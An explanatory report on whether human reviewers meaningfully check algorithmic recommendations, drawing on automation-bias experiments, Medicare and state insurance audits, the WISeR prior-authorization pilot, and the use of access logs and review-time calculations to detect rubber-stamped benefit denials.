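The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested human oversight of unfair AI recommendations in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues). The participants were 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy. Each chose 12 times between two applicants for a simulated job or loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if they chose someone who had performed well.

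About a third of the professionals decided without AI. Another third received recommendations from a model that did not use gender or nationality. The rest received recommendations from a model that used both and favored men and Germans, and the researchers warned them that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

The warning didn't make the professionals more resistant. They followed the discriminatory model as much as others followed the fair one, and the discriminatory model shifted their choices against women and Italians. Professionals working without AI had tended to favor women. The fair model removed that preference but didn't reduce bias based on nationality.

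However, neither group followed the AI closely. Even when the model clearly rated one applicant higher, professionals chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time, little better than chance. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the tendency to discount a machine's advice. The Commission's summary, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), mentions that people relied equally on both models but not how little they relied on either. A tool can therefore change the overall pattern of decisions even when reviewers often disagree with it.

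The experiment made good oversight difficult because the professionals saw only the characteristics the discriminatory model used and had no other facts to check it against. Most would also have earned more by always following either model, so resisting discrimination could cost them money. In interviews afterward, participants said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

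### Screeners who noticed that scores were wrong

Staff at a child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did better at correcting an algorithm's mistakes. They decide whether a report of possible abuse or neglect needs an investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that uses public records about the family to score each case from 1 to 20 for the risk of future harm. If the predicted risk that a child will have to leave home is high enough, the tool labels the case a "mandatory screen-in". Staff can still decide against investigating, but they need a supervisor's approval.

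The county later discovered that some of the tool's database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so the screen sometimes showed the wrong score. Using data on 11,802 referrals, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the screeners' decisions.

Screeners sent 66 percent of all cases labeled mandatory for investigation, but only 57 percent of those labeled that way by mistake. They reacted more strongly when a score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60 percent of those that should have scored higher for investigation, and around 30 percent of the others. When social workers visited the families, they accepted more than half of the underestimated cases for services, compared with 15 percent of the rest. The screeners had apparently noticed real problems that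 the displayed score did not reflect.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for this:

- Screeners heard the call and could open the county's records, which still had the correct information.
- They had discretion to depart from the score, though a mandatory label made this harder.
- They had made these decisions before the tool existed, so they knew how to read the records without it.

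The study couldn't test these reasons separately, because the fault was an accident and everyone worked under the same conditions. A newly hired screener who had always used the tool might do worse. The errors were also mostly small. A "wrong" score here means one that differs from what the model should have calculated, and even the correct score could be a poor prediction.

The figures on scores that were too high are less encouraging, and they matter more for benefit claims because, like an inflated score, a false fraud flag or an unjustified proposal to deny burdens someone who should have been left alone. Screeners' correction for inflated scores was clear only in the highest range, and even there they sent most of the wrongly labeled cases to an investigation. They may have been cautious because missing a child in danger seems worse than an unnecessary visit. An insurer's reviewer has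 different reasons for caution, so they could be biased in either direction.

Green mentions this study as an exception to the general pattern. The study is partly compatible with that pattern, because screeners could compare the score with what they heard on the phone or read in the records. They didn't have to predict a child's future better than a model trained on years of data. Noticing that a tool has missed a fact is easier than judging whether its prediction is sound when all its facts are correct.

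*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* gives another reason not to assume that doctors copy whatever software produces. In this trial with real patients, researchers looked for signs that doctors had adopted a chatbot's assessments, and found that the notes of doctors who had its help were almost indistinguishable from those of doctors who didn't. But these doctors could also question and examine the patient. The trial doesn't show whether they would have caught a wrong assessment, and some may simply have ignored the chatbot.

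### Why reviewers miss mistakes

A reviewer who sees an answer before forming her own may start from it and adjust too little, which psychologists call anchoring. In the mammogram experiment, the radiologists were far less accurate when the suggestion was wrong, which is consistent with anchoring. A doctor who opens a file already marked "deny" may likewise look for reasons to deny the claim.

De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that people rely more on software when they are short of time or their tasks are complex. The software's recommendation is the quickest thing on the screen to read, and agreeing with it usually takes the least work.

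Reviewers also get little reward for checking a tool that is usually right. If one recommendation in 50 is wrong and a proper check takes ten minutes, a reviewer who never misses a mistake will work for more than eight hours, on average, to find one. After a few days without finding any, she could reasonably conclude that checking is a waste of time. So a more accurate tool may produce fewer errors overall but leave its reviewers worse at catching the ones that remain.

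Agreeing with an algorithm can be easier, whatever the facts of the case, when disagreeing requires extra steps or risks punishment. Screeners in Allegheny County needed a supervisor's approval to disagree, and plaintiffs allege that staff at naviHealth faced discipline for it.

Finally, a reviewer may have no information beyond what the software used, or may have more but not look at it. *Black Box Warning* describes a study in which software misread heart tracings as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of the cases, and a tenth led to unnecessary drugs. The article quotes a psychologist's explanation that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information or think hard about what they have.

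### Which remedies have measured effects?

The most promising remedy is to have reviewers record their own judgment before they see the recommendation. Green cites experiments in which this improved decisions. But it can make people too attached to their first answer. In an experiment with 19 veterinary radiologists, those who recorded a provisional reading were less likely to agree with an AI tool, whether the tool was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion when they disagreed with the tool.

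Answering before seeing a model's output doesn't remove the influence of bad advice. All of the physicians in the dermatology study answered first, and they still abandoned 17 of the 48 correct answers that the model contradicted. In a randomized trial by Everett, Bunning and Chen, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, 70 clinicians saw an AI system's assessment either before or after giving their own. Their accuracy was 85 percent when they saw it before, 82 percent when they saw it after, and 75 percent with conventional resources. The order made little difference to average accuracy, but average accuracy doesn't show how well clinicians resisted the system's mistakes.

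Explaining an algorithm's recommendations doesn't reliably help people correct its mistakes. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), Jabbour and colleagues found that biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and that visual explanations didn't eliminate the harm. Other researchers found that explanations made physicians agree more often with the diagnosis on the screen, even though the explanations contained errors. Explanations can help reviewers find the relevant page, but they can also lead reviewers to think they don't need to look at it.

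Training has a limited effect. Green relies on a 2010 review by the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, which found that automation bias persists after training and explicit instructions to verify the output. In the 2025 trial with ChatGPT-4o, physicians who had training also did worse when given flawed recommendations. The trial had no untrained group, so it didn't measure how much difference the training made.

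Some agencies require written reasons, but often only from staff who override the tool. Green lists this rule among the measures that researchers still need to evaluate. The rule creates a record, but it also makes disagreeing with the tool more work than agreeing. Requiring reasons in both cases would remove that imbalance. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which people showed less automation bias when they had to answer for their decisions, which is some indirect support for this broader requirement. It would achieve little if the software also drafted the reasons.

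A second reviewer may accept the same mistake. Parasuraman and Manzey found that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals. Software may not review a case independently either. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI was told to reason independently. When it answered after the clinician, its output still included all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 48 percent of sampled cases, according to The Brighter Side's *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds*. When it answered first, the figure was 3 percent. An insurer that adds a second doctor or model would therefore do better to hide the first decision.

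Researchers are also testing warnings that vary from case to case. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a randomized trial in which 72 physicians assessed six cases alongside ChatGPT-5.1. According to the trial's registry entry, reproduced by Clinical Trials Finder, the intervention combines information about the model's usual accuracy with a color-coded confidence signal for each case. Such a signal can direct attention to doubtful recommendations, but it may give false reassurance when it shows high confidence in a wrong one.

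### How much of this applies to benefit claims?

No one in these experiments reviewed a proposed benefit denial. The Allegheny study is the closest because public employees decided real cases, but their decisions concerned investigations of families. The mammogram percentages can't be used to estimate how many bad denials an insurer's doctor would miss.

Expertise and the power to disagree don't seem to be enough to make reviewers of benefit decisions catch mistakes. Doctors followed wrong advice even when they had the relevant image or case description in front of them and no employer was pressing them to agree, and there is no obvious reason why claims doctors would be different. It is reasonable to expect reviewers to do better with the original records than with only the software's inputs, though the evidence for this comes mainly from one county.

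An insurer's working conditions probably make its reviewers less likely to correct the software. Reviewers may have less time than the doctors in these experiments, and they work for the company that pays if they approve. They also seldom learn that a denial was wrong, because so few patients appeal. This is more of an inference, and the experiments don't measure the size of the effect.

Some benefit reviews may be easier than the experimental tasks. A reviewer can check whether a patient has already tried physiotherapy by reading her notes, if they are complete. Green's doubts apply more strongly when the reviewer has to predict whether she will need 17 more days of nursing care.

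An insurer could test its own reviewers without putting any patient at risk. It could take closed cases that independent doctors have already decided, randomly attach correct recommendations to some and wrong ones to others, and have its medical directors review them under normal time limits. If it also varied whether the directors could see the full medical record, it would learn whether seeing the record helps them catch wrong denials.

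## What do regulators check at present?

A regulator can check whether a qualified person signed a denial, whether the denial was correct, and whether the signer considered the file. A signature and a license are enough for the first check, and another clinician can do the second by rereading the records. But a denial can pass both even if the original reviewer never opened the file, and current inspections rarely check whether the reviewer did.

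### Audits of Medicare Advantage plans

CMS regularly audits the companies that run Medicare Advantage plans. To review coverage decisions, it collects a list of all the requests the company handled in a set period, with the date each request arrived, the date the plan decided it and the decision. CMS checks the whole list against the deadlines and then picks a sample of cases. Company staff open those files on screen while the auditors watch remotely.

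The auditors can see the case file, which includes the request, the medical records that came with it, the plan's notes and the denial letter to the patient. They can also ask who made the decision and whether that person was qualified. This is good evidence of whether the denial was right. But the file contains everything the plan had, so the auditors can't tell from it which pages the reviewer read.

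The standard lists that CMS collects from plans show when a request arrived and when the plan decided it, but not how long the reviewer worked on it. If a request arrives at 9 a.m. on Monday and the plan denies it at 3 p.m. on Thursday, the list shows 78 hours, whether a doctor spent forty minutes on the case or one second. CMS doesn't routinely collect the software's access logs with the lists, though an auditor who became suspicious could ask for them.

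CMS publishes its findings by type of failure, such as a late decision, an inappropriate denial or an unclear letter. The health department's inspector general reported in 2018 that CMS had cited 56 percent of the contracts it audited in 2015 for inappropriate denials and 45 percent for incomplete or incorrect denial letters. These findings don't show whether a reviewer misjudged the records or never looked at them.

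### State examinations and the new AI questionnaire

State insurance departments use market conduct examinations to check how insurers treat customers. Examiners can demand company records, question staff and pull a sample of denied claims. For denials on medical grounds, they typically check that the insurer met its deadlines, gave a reason and had a suitable clinician make the decision. Regulators in California and Texas also have express powers to inspect the software insurers use in these decisions. About half the states have adopted a 2023 NAIC bulletin, which tells insurers that examiners may ask how they develop, test and use AI.

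NAIC has since been piloting an AI Systems Evaluation Tool, which is a set of questions for insurers. Foley & Lardner's *What To Do If You Receive an NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool* lists 12 initial states: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin. The questions come in four parts:

- how much the company uses AI
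- how it governs AI, answered as a narrative or a checklist
- details of its high-risk systems
- the data behind its models

The pilot began in March 2026. According to NAIC (2026), states are using the tool in market conduct examinations, reviews of insurers' finances, and general inquiries. Its use is optional. The law firm Fenwick expected NAIC to revise the tool in September and October, publish it again for comment, and adopt it at its November 2026 meeting.

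The most relevant request concerns human oversight. Monitaur, a vendor whose blog covers the pilot, reports that regulators want real examples of a person challenging, changing or stopping an AI output, and that a policy of keeping a human in the loop is not enough. This request is better than most because regulators are asking for evidence that the reviewer affected a result. But the insurer may choose the examples. A company with 100,000 denials could present five impressive examples, and the examiner would learn little about the rest unless she also asked how often reviewers disagree with the AI.

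Foley & Lardner notes that the states intend to use their examination powers to keep companies' answers confidential. Companies may be more candid as a result, but patients and researchers won't be able to check what the regulators accepted.

### What accreditation requires

Private accreditation bodies also inspect insurers. The best known is the National Committee for Quality Assurance (NCQA), which requires a physician or other appropriate practitioner to review every denial based on medical necessity. Its surveyors read a sample of denial files, starting with eight and going up to 30 if they find problems.

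As proof that the practitioner reviewed the case, NCQA accepts a signature or initials, a unique electronic identifier, or a signed staff note that names the person who decided. A doctor who denies 50 claims with one click could leave a valid identifier on every file. The standards also require the insurer to gather relevant clinical information. A file with only two billing codes might fail that requirement, but a file with complete records would probably meet it even if the doctor never opened them.

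NCQA also expects insurers to check at least once a year that their reviewers apply the criteria consistently. This can catch an unusually strict reviewer, but not a whole team of doctors who accept every software recommendation, because their decisions would all match.

URAC, another accreditor, separates the stages of review. Staff without clinical training may only screen requests, a nurse may approve them, and only a qualified clinical peer may deny them. These rules again deal mainly with who makes the decision.

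### The WISeR pilot

Traditional Medicare has required little prior authorization. Since January 2026, CMS has been testing much wider use of it in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington under the WISeR pilot. The pilot covers services that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, including steroid injections for back pain, nerve stimulators and some skin substitutes for wounds. One technology company handles the reviews in each state. A provider can skip prior authorization, but the company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays.

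CMS promises in its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* that a human clinician with relevant expertise will review every "non-affirmation", the program's term for refusing a request. CMS also wants the companies to approve requests automatically wherever possible. Software can therefore approve requests but only people can deny them, which is the same arrangement insurers describe.

The contractors earn money only from refusals. CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) sets out the calculation:

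*payment = average Medicare spending × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier*

The average is for that service in that area and excludes the patient's share. The discount is the proportion of such claims that Medicare already denied as medically unnecessary in 2025, because the contractor can't take credit for those savings. The quality multiplier is 100, 95 or 90 percent, depending on the contractor's quality score.

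If a procedure costs Medicare $4,000 on average and the discount is 10 percent, the contractor earns $900 for a refusal, or $810 if it has the lowest quality score. It earns nothing if it approves the request, whether at first or on a resubmission within 120 days, or if the claim succeeds on appeal.

CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* argues that these rules discourage bad refusals. Contractors receive one payment per patient for a given service and must bear the cost of every resubmission. CMS can also withhold payments or remove a contractor from the program. The argument works when the provider resubmits with a good case, but it is weaker when the provider or patient gives up, because the refusal then stands and the contractor keeps the money. If half of the refusals in the example stood, each refusal would still earn the contractor $450 on average, less the cost of handling resubmissions.

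The quality penalty is also small. A contractor that lost 15 percent of the available quality points would still receive full payment. One that fell to the lowest band could make up the loss with about 11 percent more paid refusals, as long as CMS didn't take stronger action. CMS's actuary warned that vendors would have "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible", according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used*. That incentive makes the quality of the human check more important, though it doesn't prove that any particular refusal was wrong.

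### What CMS checks in the pilot

CMS says it audits whether the contractors' decisions match Medicare's coverage criteria and whether they arrive on time, normally within three days. An accuracy audit can find wrong denials that nobody appealed. But a contractor could pass one if its software was usually right and its clinicians signed whatever the software proposed.

The *Participant Guide* describes the clinician's task as a medical review to "confirm" that the request doesn't meet the criteria, which implies that a person or system has already concluded that it doesn't. CMS doesn't require the clinician to form a judgment before seeing that conclusion.

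Some cases can also end before a clinician has read anything. The contractor dismisses a request that lacks required information, such as a valid Medicare number, without considering medical necessity, and the provider must start again. If a provider has skipped prior authorization and doesn't send the medical records within 45 days, the regional Medicare contractor denies the claim. There may be good administrative reasons for both rules.

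CMS requires one potentially useful record. When a contractor reviews a claim after treatment, it must send its "medical review log" to the regional Medicare contractor for audit purposes. The guide doesn't specify what the log should contain. If it includes only the reviewer's name, the date and the conclusion, it won't show how carefully the reviewer examined the claim.

### Did one contractor approve only 47 percent?

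HEALTH CARE un-covered's *New Report* says that one contractor in Washington approved 47 percent of the requests it decided through March 30, 2026. Virtix Health is the only WISeR contractor there. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), the digital-rights group that obtained the program's records, doesn't give the same percentage, but it supports the figure by describing a March 30 status report in which Virtix had denied more requests than it approved. Two companies together had denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months.

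The figure is far below the 93 percent approval rate in Medicare Advantage, but CMS chose the WISeR services because it suspected waste, so a lower rate was likely. A refusal can also mean that a document was missing. The percentage counts decisions, and one patient may account for several. If the contractor refused every request once and approved it on the second try, only half of its decisions would be approvals, even though every patient would eventually get the treatment.

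A patient can still suffer from the delay. Michael Edgerly, a Vietnam veteran in Washington with severe back pain, waited three weeks for a decision on a steroid injection, which Virtix refused. Approval took four more weeks, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered. If it came through a resubmission, Virtix earned nothing from the refusal, but Edgerly still waited seven weeks.

A high approval rate wouldn't prove that requests were reviewed well either. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer, the Ohio contractor, told CMS that its software wasn't ready and that it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready. Innovaccer called this "the only path available" because CMS wouldn't delay the start. Ohio patients may have been better off, but nobody was meaningfully reviewing their requests.

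Later approval rates will be hard to compare with those from March. In July 2026, contractors were due to start exempting providers who had submitted at least ten requests and had at least 90 percent approved. Removing those providers leaves a larger share of doubtful requests, so the approval rate can fall even if reviewers apply the same standards.

Researchers Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett measured the program's effect on care by comparing the six states with the rest of the country before and after the launch. They found that steroid injections fell 15.0 percent and the other targeted services fell 19.5 percent, according to HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026). Neprash said they couldn't yet tell whether the missing care had been wasteful or necessary. Part of the drop may also come from doctors not making requests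 because they expected a refusal or didn't want the paperwork. An audit of decisions would not detect those cases.

### What the released records show

EFF sued CMS under the Freedom of Information Act in March 2026. EFF (2026) said in its complaint that the public couldn't tell whether WISeR had meaningful safeguards against bias and wrongful denials. EFF published about 1,000 pages of records in September and a second set on October 27. The records include contracts, status reports and CMS's letters to four of the six contractors. Hanson summarized those letters in the Newsweek article *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear*.

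| Contractor | What CMS raised in February or March 2026 | The company's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon, New Jersey | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days | Took "full responsibility" and said it had resolved most of the causes |
| Zyter, Arizona | No decision letters sent to providers or patients | Said the problems were technical and didn't affect clinical review |
| Virtix Health, Washington | Blank or incomplete letters, and "denial patterns that raise questions" | None in the release |
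| Innovaccer, Ohio | Online portal still closed after an extended deadline | None in the release |

CMS was supervising these companies. It demanded a corrective plan from Innovaccer and threatened to withhold payments. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *CMS Slaps Its Own A.I. Contractor in Controversial WISeR Program* reports that CMS ordered one contractor to take corrective action in July. EFF says Virtix had to submit a corrective plan, and is probably describing the same action.

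The letters mostly describe problems that CMS could find by counting: late decisions, missing letters and a portal that didn't open. Only the remark about Virtix's denial patterns concerns the substance of its decisions. Zyter's assurance about clinical review may be true, but an absence of complaints about the reviewers isn't evidence for it, because patients and providers can't watch the reviewers work.

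CMS has publicly told its critics that clinicians review every refusal, the coverage rules haven't changed, and contractors lose money for inaccurate decisions. EFF replies that "having a human in the loop is probably not enough" (quoted in TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*). The experiments on automation bias give that concern some support. But the reported records don't establish that WISeR's clinicians are rubber-stamping refusals, because they don't show how long clinicians spend on a file or how often they reject the software's advice.

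The pilot could also end for political reasons. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found in May that CMS should have submitted the WISeR notice to Congress before it took effect. Olsen (2026) reported in *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot* that the Senate nevertheless voted in July against ending the pilot. Hanson notes that a House committee had approved a ban on funding it and the current spending law expires on December 11.

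### Has a regulator punished anyone because nobody reviewed the case?

The clearest official finding came in 2015, when the Labor Department faulted Michigan for making automatic fraud findings in unemployment benefit cases. The department's later case against a health claims administrator over bulk denials ended in a settlement, so no court ruled on the allegation.

UnitedHealth paid about $15.6 million in a 2021 settlement with the Labor Department and New York's attorney general. The case also involved an algorithm, which flagged patients who had many therapy sessions, but the main legal complaint was that the company had restricted mental health care more tightly than other care. That complaint would have stood even if a doctor had carefully read every flagged file.

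There is no well-known case of a regulator fining a health insurer specifically because no person considered its denials. That doesn't show that the practice is rare, because it is hard to prove. An inspector can prove that a decision was late by comparing two dates, or that a reviewer was unqualified by checking a licensing register. To prove that a licensed doctor signed a denial on time without reading the case, she needs evidence of what the doctor did between receiving the case and signing, which regulators don't routinely collect.

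## What can time records and access logs prove?

Claims-review software often records what reviewers open and when. An auditor can use those records to reconstruct what a reviewer did between receiving a case and denying it.

### One denial, second by second

Suppose a doctor asks an insurer to cover a powered wheelchair. The file contains a physiotherapist's six-page assessment and 31 pages of the doctor's own notes. The insurer's systems recorded these events:

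| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:02:11 | The tool marks the request "criteria not met" |
| 10:41:07 | A medical director opens the case and sees the tool's result |
| 10:41:52 | She opens the physiotherapist's assessment |
| 10:44:30 | She closes the assessment |
| 10:45:03 | She enters a denial |

The reviewer had the case open for 3 minutes and 56 seconds, and the assessment for 2 minutes and 38 seconds. She saw the tool's result before any medical record, and she didn't open the doctor's notes in this system. If the denial letter relies on something in those notes, she must have learned it from the tool, a colleague's summary or somewhere outside the system.

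The auditor should also look for other denials with the same time stamp. If 49 others are stamped 10:45:03, the medical director may have signed them as a batch. But some programs hold individual decisions and save them all to the database at once, so the auditor needs to know when the director clicked to sign.

To reconstruct a decision reliably, an auditor needs:

- the tool's original output, with its time and software version, even if a later result replaced it
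- a personal login for each reviewer, and every occasion on which she opened or closed the case
- the documents and pages that the screen displayed, and any summary it displayed in their place
- the time at which each document arrived
- the time of the reviewer's decision, separate from the time at which the system stored it or produced the letter
- the difference between the clocks, if the records come from several systems

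An experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026) suggests why the list of opened documents matters. An AI model, standing in for a human reviewer, checked drafts that contained a wrong figure. It corrected the error in all 20 reviews where it looked up a line exposing it, and it had never looked at such a line in the 16 reviews where it missed the error. The results would probably be less clear-cut with doctors, who can open the right page and still misread it.

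### How long do the records last?

American law doesn't clearly require insurers to keep all of these records. The security rule under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, requires health plans to record and examine activity in systems that hold electronic patient data, but it doesn't list the events to record. Plans must keep the documentation the rule requires for six years, though whether that includes raw access logs is debatable. Medicare Advantage organizations must keep records relating to their contracts for ten years, but that rule doesn't specifically mention records of which documents a reviewer opened.

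Once the postponed duties of the EU AI Act apply, organizations that use high-risk AI systems will have to keep the systems' automatic logs for at least six months. These logs record the AI system's activity, so they may not show what the human reviewer read.

Six months is too short a time to keep logs for many benefit disputes. Members of an employer health plan have about that long just to file an appeal, and the discovery order in the *Lokken* case reaches back to 2017. American courts require a company to preserve relevant records once it expects a lawsuit, but by then it may have deleted the logs on a routine schedule. A sensible minimum would be to keep them for as long as a claimant can sue or a regulator can audit the decision, whichever is longer.

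### The capacity test

Even without access logs, an auditor can calculate the most time that cases can have received on average:

*most time per case, on average = paid review hours ÷ number of decisions*

A hypothetical county employs six people to review applications for housing support, each for 35 hours a week. Together they issue 4,200 decisions a week. Their 210 hours allow at most three minutes per decision on average. If meetings, training and phone calls take ten hours of each person's week, that limit falls to about 2 minutes and 9 seconds, or about three seconds per page for a 40-page file.

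The auditor has to count approvals as well as refusals, because both take reviewers' time. Paid hours can also understate the hours people work. The Government Accountability Office's *Social Security Disability* (2021) surveyed 54 judges who hear disability appeals. Nineteen said that working unpaid time or giving up leave greatly affected their ability to meet their annual target. Login records or a generous allowance for overtime would correct for this.

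A witness in a case involving Aetna testified that one medical director can rule on 10,000 cases a year, according to ProPublica. In a 2,000-hour working year, that allows an average of at most 12 minutes per case. This could be enough for many requests, so the number alone doesn't show that the reviews were inadequate.

Cigna's managers apparently used a version of the same calculation to measure output. Rucker and Armstrong (2024), in *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her to Review Patients' Cases Too Quickly*, examined the company's monthly dashboards for early 2022. Cigna gave each task a "handle time", such as four minutes for a prior authorization request. The reporters multiplied each doctor's cases by the handle times and divided the total by the hours worked. The result matched the dashboard's score for 87 percent of the doctors and came within one or two percentage points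 for all but one of the rest.

Dividing the handle time by the score gives the time available for each case. Debby Day, a medical director, had to raise her score to at least 70 percent or risk dismissal. A doctor who handled only prior authorizations and scored exactly 70 percent would have had 5.7 minutes to review each one.

Cigna told the reporters that their copy of the dashboard was inaccurate, but didn't explain how. It also said the handle times were the average time its doctors took, whereas Day and others understood them as maximums. If they were averages, Cigna was already measuring review times, and an auditor could ask for the individual times.

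### Why the average isn't enough

An average review time can hide how many cases went unreviewed. Suppose a doctor denies 100 claims, signing 90 in one second each and reading the other ten files for ten minutes each. The mean is about 61 seconds per denial, but no denial took close to 61 seconds, and 90 percent of the patients had no review. This matters less for Cigna's bulk denials, because with a mean of 1.2 seconds, very few could have had a long review. Most averages will be harder to interpret.

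The median review time can also mislead. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a paper on software security, proposes comparing it with the time allowed for a decision. In the example the median is one second, which exposes the problem. But if the doctor had signed 45 denials in one second each and read 55 files for ten minutes each, the median would be ten minutes, which would hide the 45 denials she signed without reading the files.

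The auditor needs the time for every decision, or at least a count of decisions in narrow bands, such as under five seconds and five to 30 seconds. She should split these times by reviewer, because combined times can hide one doctor who signs everything among four careful ones. She should also split them by case type, because simple drug requests naturally take less time than hospital discharges.

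An auditor could help settle a dispute at Cigna by comparing the times for approvals and denials of similar requests. The company told Rucker and Armstrong that approving claims is far quicker than denying them, because a denial requires a deeper look at clinical data, a letter and possibly a call to the treating doctor. A former medical director said denying a request was far quicker, because nurses had already supplied wording for the denial.

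### How short is too short?

The minimum review time has to fit the type of case. An auditor can start with the physical minimum by timing someone who knows the system as they open a case, go straight to the necessary document and enter a decision as fast as possible, without reading. If this takes 15 seconds, a reviewer who denied a case that was open for only six seconds in total can't have looked at that document on that system.

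The auditor can then set a minimum plausible review time by asking independent clinicians to decide a random sample of the same files. The clinicians should use the same screens and search functions as the insurer's doctors, but not see the tool's recommendation. One of their fast times is a fairer minimum than a typical one, because the insurer's doctors may be very experienced. Suppose the clinicians' median is nine minutes, and only 5 percent of their reviews take less than two. A denial made in 60 seconds would then need an explanation, but one made in five minutes would not.

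Longer files should usually have longer minimum review times. Adults typically read around 240 words a minute, so a 20-page file with 300 words per page would take about 25 minutes to read in full. That would be too strict a minimum, because a reviewer can skip irrelevant pages. The auditor should count the pages relevant to the coverage rule, excluding duplicates, and check how much longer the independent clinicians take when there are more of these pages.

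The US Social Security Administration has not adjusted its target for appeals judges to account for longer case files. Since 2007 it has expected each judge to issue at least 500 decisions and dismissals a year, or one for every four hours of a 2,000-hour year. GAO reports that the average file grew from 166 pages in 2008 to 940 in 2020. A judge who spent all four hours reading would have had 87 seconds per page in 2008 and 15 in 2020. The four hours also have to cover the hearing and the written decision.

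Officials said judges had found efficient ways to review large files. Judges replied that they can't skim, because a few sentences among hundreds of pages may decide the case. The agency had never formally reassessed the target. Average file length in 2020 ranged from 640 pages in Jackson, Mississippi, to 1,290 in Cincinnati, so a single national minimum would fit neither office well.

The capacity test can also use a minimum review time. If a proper review of a housing application takes at least five minutes, the county's 2 minutes and 9 seconds per case allows proper review of at most 43 percent of applications.

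### Published times for similar work

The doctors whom state agencies hire to read medical records in disability claims provide some useful comparisons. Wadhwani and Reicher (2019), in *Denied*, investigated Tennessee, which paid these doctors a flat rate per file. GAO's *Social Security Administration* (2021) covers all 52 agencies that do this work. Public News Service (2019) reported that more than half of Tennessee's contract doctors worked faster than a "federal standard" of one and a half cases an hour. But Social Security officials told GAO that their policy doesn't require productivity standards for these doctors, so the status of that figure is unclear.

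*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) offers another comparison. It studied debt cases in Los Angeles, where court attorneys check more than a dozen legal requirements before a judge rules against someone who hasn't responded to a lawsuit.

| Reviewers | Time per case | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles court attorneys | 4 minutes | Working hours divided by cases |
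| Trained law students, reviewing similar files | 14.1 minutes | Average time for about 55 pages |
| One Tennessee disability doctor | 12 minutes | Average for 9,088 files in a year |
| Disability doctors in one state | At least 10 minutes on average | The agency's limit of six cases an hour |
| Disability doctors, reported federal standard | 40 minutes | One and a half cases an hour |

The law students' 14.1 minutes comes closest to the timed review an auditor needs, although they were checking legal requirements, not medical ones. The Tennessee figure shows only how fast one quick doctor worked. He earned $420,000 that year, and 80 percent of the cases he reviewed ended in denial. Using his pace as a baseline could make the standard too fast for careful review. The limit of six cases an hour is somewhat better evidence, since the agency introduced it because officials saw quality fall at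 higher speeds. None of these times comes from independent clinicians reviewing insurance claims, so an auditor would still have to collect her own.

The Los Angeles results are consistent with four minutes being too short. Among 188 cases that debt buyers won, Worledge and colleagues found that 4 percent had defects that should have prevented the judgment, and 10 percent should have ended in a smaller judgment. But the study didn't include a court that takes longer for comparison.

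GAO found no clear link between how agencies paid their disability doctors and how accurate the decisions were. Errors that could come from misreading medical evidence affected 3.7 percent of cases where agencies paid doctors per case and 3.3 percent where they paid them hourly or by salary, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. This is only indirect evidence about speed, because GAO compared payment methods and couldn't tell whether a doctor or another employee made each error.

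### When the clock misleads

A very short review can be good enough. If a clinic submits the same bill twice, the reviewer needs to see only that the insurer has already paid it. A plain exclusion, such as one for cosmetic surgery, may take one line to settle. Better software can also shorten a review without making it worse. In the debt study, law students with an AI tool that cited the relevant passages checked the average requirement 25.9 percent faster than students without it and were 6 percent more accurate.

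A nurse may have read the file before the doctor opened it, as Iinuma described at Aetna. In disability claims, an examiner gathers the evidence and prepares the file. The auditor should look at these colleagues' records too, but she can't simply add their times to the doctor's. Day told Rucker and Armstrong about a nurse who recommended denying an ultrasound of the neck as unnecessary, when the patient had injured a hip. A doctor who relied on the nurse's account would have repeated the mistake. If the law requires the doctor to consider the patient's history, the time the nurse spent on the file doesn't meet that requirement.

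Day and another former medical director said people at Cigna called the quick acceptance of a nurse's denial "click and close". Cigna said it was unaware of the term and wouldn't tolerate the practice. In such a case, a good access log would show that the doctor accepted the nurse's wording and opened no medical records.

Long times can be just as misleading, because an open screen doesn't prove that anyone is reading it. A doctor who opens ten cases at 2:00 and signs them all at 2:30 produces five hours of open time in half an hour. The auditor can count overlapping time only once and remove long periods without activity, but this may remove real reading time, since someone reading a dense page may not touch the mouse for several minutes. Staff who know that managers are watching the times may also leave cases open on purpose.

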